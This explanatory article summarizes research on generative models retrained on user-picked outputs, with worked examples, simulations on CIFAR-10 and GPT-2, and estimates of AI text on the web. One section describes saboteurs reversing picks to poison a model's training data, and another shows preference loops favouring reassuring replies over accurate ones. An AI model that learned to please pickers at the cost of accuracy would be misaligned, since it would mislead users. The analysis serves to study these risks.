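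Checking answers independently helps more than drawing extra samples. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using a tool to check answers before they count towards the vote, so that a popular wrong answer can lose. This is practical in mathematics, where a program can redo a calculation, but harder for the tenant's question. If many web pages give an out-of-date deadline for disputing a deposit, a model might repeat it in 60 of 64 answers, and she would learn more from a single link to the current law.

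## Theory and simulation of repeated retraining on what users pick

Training each new model on the replies that users picked from the last one can narrow its output, much as rewarding a model for its most common answer does. Several research groups have worked out what happens as this loop repeats. They measure success by how well a model satisfies the people who pick, and a model can do well on that measure without becoming more accurate.

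### A small preference, repeated

Suppose a model answers questions like the tenant's in two styles, each half of the time. Style A is warm and reassuring, and style B is short and plain. Each user sees two replies drawn at random and keeps one. When the replies differ in style, users keep the one in style A 55% of the time. The next model uses each style as often as it appears among the kept replies.

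If A's share is p, both replies are in style A with probability p², and the user has to keep an A. The styles differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and in 55% of those cases the user keeps A. A's share in the next round is therefore

p² + 0.55 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.1p(1 − p)

In the last column below, 20% of each round's training data is reference data, split evenly between the styles.

| Rounds of retraining | A's share, picks only | A's share, 20% reference data |
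|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 52% |
| 10 | 73% | 59% |
| 22 | 90% | 60% |
| 45 | 99% | 60% |

After 22 rounds, users' tastes have not changed. Users who see both styles still prefer B 45% of the time, but about four in five users now see two replies in style A, so they can't choose B. The loop also doesn't select for correctness. If replies in style A give the right deadline 70% of the time and replies in style B do so 90% of the time, the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% over those 22 rounds.

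Reference data limits the drift because it supplies the same number of B replies every round, however rare B has become in the model's own output. With 5% reference data, A settles at about 80%. With 1%, A settles at about 95%, so B becomes rare but does not disappear.

### The general result

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this loop for any kind of output. The model offers K outputs, and the user picks one with a probability proportional to its Bradley-Terry strength. If p(x) is the current share of output x, its share in the next round is

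p(x) × average of [K × strength of x / (strength of x + total strength of its K − 1 rivals)]

The average covers all the sets of rivals the model might produce. An output exactly as strong as its rivals has a multiplier of 1 and keeps its share. Stronger outputs gain share and weaker ones lose it.

When the model trains only on picks, the average reward, measured here by strength, rises every round towards the highest level that the original model could reach. At the same time, the variance of the reward shrinks to zero. The two results are connected, because each round's gain is at least

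((K − 1)/K) × variance / highest strength

Users' choices can raise the average appeal of the outputs only while some outputs appeal more than others. In the example, A's share grows fastest when the two styles are equally common and hardly grows once B is rare.

The loop can only produce outputs that the original model could have produced. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they all remain, in the same proportions to each other as at the start, and any output that users like even slightly less disappears.

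More options make each pick more selective. With four replies instead of two, A would reach 53.8% after one round. With a very large number, it would reach 55% after one round and pass 90% after 11 rounds instead of 22. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that, with very many options, t rounds of picking have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of 1/t for moving away from the original model. Developers who use that method choose the penalty, but in the retraining loop it weakens automatically every round.

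The image generator Midjourney is a real example of one round of picking. It makes four images for each request, and the user can ask for a larger version of a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only images that users enlarged this way.

To test the theory, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images, a formula standing in for users selected 2,500, and the generator trained on those. When the formula favoured aeroplanes, the generator ended up making almost only aeroplanes.

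In a second test, the formula gave higher rewards to pictures that an image-recognition program could identify confidently. The formula did not explicitly favour any of the ten subjects, but the program identified some more confidently than others, so their proportions became increasingly unequal. Selecting for one quality can therefore remove variety in another. Mixing in real photographs kept the subjects roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

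The proof that reference data keeps the model close to its starting point applies only when picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of options shown to users. For a site like Midjourney, with four options, that means less than a quarter. Exceeding this limit doesn't necessarily make the model unstable. It still settles in the example with 20% reference data, where picks are far above the limit.

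### When pickers disagree

Some users may pick dishonestly, for instance to sabotage a rival company's model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, proved that the average reward for honest users still rises if the malicious picks correlate positively with honest users' tastes. If the correlation is negative, the reward may fluctuate or fall.

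When honest users have only a weak preference, a few saboteurs can reverse the outcome. In the two-style example, if more than one in eleven users always pick B when they can, B wins more than half of the mixed pairs and starts to take over. If honest users preferred A 90% of the time, saboteurs would have to make up more than 44% of users. Careless users do much less harm. Even if a fifth of all picks were recorded the wrong way round at random, A would still win 53% of mixed pairs and take over, though more slowly.

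Wei and Zhang found a similar difference in simulations with CIFAR-10, in which the generator made 50,000 images a round and kept 25,000. The simulated users liked aeroplanes best and cars second best. When they reversed 20% of the preference labels at random, the generator still made a reasonable number of both, although results varied a lot between runs. When Wei and Zhang chose which 20% to reverse, the generator eventually made mostly the subjects that users liked least. A test with 100 kinds of image gave a similar result.

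Real images pulled the generator back towards the mix in the real data, but not towards what users wanted. In the two-style example, if a fifth of users always pick B and 20% of the training data is reference data split evenly between A and B, A settles at about 39% instead of disappearing, but honest users would have chosen a share above half.

Companies also select outputs, before the public does. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model's owner chooses outputs for training and the public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share. If the owner and the public prefer the same outputs, variety disappears faster. In the example, two selections per round, each favouring A by 55% to 45%, would take A past 90% in 11 rounds. If their favourites only partly overlap, only the outputs that both like best survive.

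Falahati and colleagues conclude that if the owner's and the public's favourites don't overlap at all, the owner decides which outputs survive and the public can only choose among those. This result depends on their simplifying assumption that each new model exactly matches the owner's selection. If every training example had to pass both selections, opposite preferences of 55% would nearly cancel out, and A would still have about 51% after 100 rounds.

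They also proved that when the favourites differ, a loop of this kind can't have three desirable properties at once: keeping what only one side likes best, giving both sides equal influence, and ending in the same place wherever it starts. They assume that the original data becomes a negligible part of the total. A developer who keeps adding reference data could preserve outputs that both sides would otherwise eliminate.

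### Models that learn from each other

A model that also learns from outputs picked by another model's users can move away from what its own users prefer, even if everyone picks honestly. Suppose half of a model's training data is reference data, split evenly between A and B, and the other half is outputs that users picked. The model's own users supply 60% of the picked outputs, and 60% of their picks are A. A rival model's users supply the other 40%, and only 20% of their picks are A. The picked data is then 44% A, so adding more of it lowers A's share of the training data.

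*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reproduced this effect with two image generators trained on CIFAR-10, one with simulated users who liked warm colours and the other with simulated users who liked cool colours. Each generator trained on 8,000 images per round, half of them real and half picked. The first generator then received 2,000 more picked images per round. The extra picks made it better at satisfying its own users when no more than 30% of its generated training images came from the other model, and worse when the share was larger.

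Picking can also backfire even when the picks directly improve a model. For example, users of a captioning model might pick captions that are slightly more accurate and also longer. An image generator trained on these longer captions makes more cluttered images, and the captioning model becomes less accurate when it trains on those images. If this loss is larger than the direct gain from the picks, more picking lowers accuracy.

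Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example of such a reversal, but with their numbers, repeated retraining would move the models away from the balance point they calculate. A larger numerical test, run for 100 rounds, is more convincing. When two models influenced each other strongly, more picking for the first model lowered the second's score, although the picks on their own should have raised it.

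Picking can also have little effect when the training examples don't match the task. One test used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. One copy had to summarize long articles and the other had to reword short texts, and each trained only on examples from the other. Both improved on the kind of text they trained on, but their scores on their own tasks hardly changed.

### Tastes that drift

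All these models assume that tastes stay fixed, but people may come to like what they see often. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' tastes move a small step towards the model's average output after every round. Without reference data, any output that starts out common enough and close enough to what users already like can then become the only one the model produces. This happens because users' picks make the output more common, and seeing it more often makes users like it more.

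In the two-style example, suppose users have no preference when the styles are equally common, and A's win rate rises by one percentage point for every five points its share rises. A eventually takes over completely if it starts at 55% and disappears if it starts at 45%. The early lead decides the outcome, as it partly did for the songs in Music Lab, even though neither style is better.

With 5% reference data, split evenly, A ends up at either 84% or 16%, depending on whether it led early. Above about 9% reference data, A returns to 50% wherever it starts. Wei and colleagues proved that, in general, enough reference data leaves only one possible outcome. However, their guarantee assumes the worst case and is far too strict to use as a guide. At the settings in their main experiments, it holds only if fewer than one training example in ten billion is picked, yet they got stable results when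 10% were picked.

Those experiments ran for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10. In each round, the generator made 10,000 images and simulated users picked 5,000 of them. When users initially preferred aeroplanes and the generator trained only on their picks, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of its output to more than 95%. When users initially preferred cats, cats dominated instead. With 50% reference data, aeroplanes levelled off at about half of the output, and with 90%, all ten subjects kept nearly equal shares.

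The picking worked the same way with text. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, wrote 5,000 short news items per round, and simulated users who favoured sport picked 2,500 of them. After ten rounds, more than 90% of the items were about sport. GPT-2 matched its training data less closely than the theory assumes. Even when it trained only on real news split evenly among the four topics, it did not write about them equally often.

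These results are better evidence for the effect of picking than for that of drifting tastes. Users' tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so about 82% of the original taste remained after 20 rounds. Even if tastes had stayed fixed, two groups with different tastes would have ended up with different models. When the researchers made tastes drift much faster, aeroplanes came to dominate the output more slowly, because the generator's mixed output at first weakened users' preference for them.

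The simulated preferences were also extreme. At these settings, a user who liked aeroplanes would choose a picture of one over a picture of a cat about 99% of the time if shown only the two. This helps explain why a 20% share of reference data only slightly slowed the takeover, even though the same share limits A to 60% in the two-style example. All the studies of image generators used formulas in place of people, so they show what the loop would do with given tastes but don't measure the tastes of real users.

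Carefully chosen reference data can protect subjects better than a larger amount of evenly mixed data, but the developer has to know in advance which subjects to protect. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to remain at least 8% of the images. All four fell below that share with 50% evenly mixed reference data, but stayed above it with only 33% when nearly all the reference images were of those four subjects.

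### Retraining without selection

Models can also lose variety when they train on their own outputs without users choosing among them, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose 1% of a model's replies are in a rare style, and the next model trains on 100 replies chosen at random. There is a 37% chance that none of them has that style, and once it is gone, no later round can bring it back. With 10,000 replies, the chance of losing it in one round is practically zero. Real models also make small learning errors, which can build up over many rounds.

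Collapse tends to remove whatever is rare, including a style that everyone would have liked, whereas curation removes what people like less, even if it is common at first, and can help a rare favourite spread. Both can happen together. In one set of tests by Wei and colleagues on a second type of image generator, aeroplanes made up nearly 60% of the output after ten rounds, and the pictures also became blurry.

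Repeated retraining doesn't always lead to collapse. Zhang and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues, who found that indiscriminate retraining can make rare kinds of data disappear, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who argue that adding generated data to the real data, rather than replacing it, can limit the damage. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if users don't pick among the outputs, a model that already fits the real data well can keep retraining on a mixture of real and generated data and return to its best fit after a small disturbance. When users do pick, the model can't stay at that fit because their choices keep pushing it towards what they prefer.

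Real data doesn't necessarily keep different companies' models distinct, either. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, studied many models that each trained on their own real data and on one another's unselected outputs. The models stabilized under certain conditions, but sharing outputs made them more alike.

### How closely the web fits the theory

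The web still contains much text that could serve as reference data. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. They combined the results of two detection programs, corrected for the programs' errors, and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

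At that level, users' picks should only slightly affect a model trained on the whole archive. Suppose all the AI text came from users' picks between the two styles, and the other 76% of the training data was evenly split. A 55% preference would then take A's share to only about 51%, and even a 99% preference would take it to about 58%. These figures probably overstate the effect, because some of the AI text is human writing that a model only edited, and much of the rest was never chosen from alternatives.

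Popular parts of the web contain less AI text. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites as more central if they had many links from other well-linked sites, and found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites and 27.5% of pages on the least central. A developer who favoured well-linked sites would collect more human writing. But links to a site are a poor measure of how people treat individual AI outputs, since the most central sites are mostly large platforms and institutions.

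Social media may favour AI text. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) analysed 995,629 posts and found that AI writing was associated with more engagement. This is a correlation, and the fifth of posts that looked most like AI writing were also 7.5 percentage points more likely to ask readers for engagement than the fifth that looked least like it. However, authors who moved towards AI writing did not start asking more often. The comparison also does not show whether people share the best-liked AI replies and discard the others, which the retraining loop requires.

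Wei and colleagues cite studies in which AI assistance altered the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's writing, made different people's creative work more alike, and shifted their opinions when the assistant was biased. These effects could weaken the protection that human text provides, because text that people write themselves may come to resemble the models' output. However, the theory depends on changes in which of two replies people would pick, which are different from changes in their writing or opinions.

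The loop is more likely to matter in post-training, where a company can use picks from its own product and retrain often. At Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, 22 rounds would take less than five days. If the company trained only on picks, even a 55% preference could change a model's style within a week, though each release would change it by only two or three percentage points.
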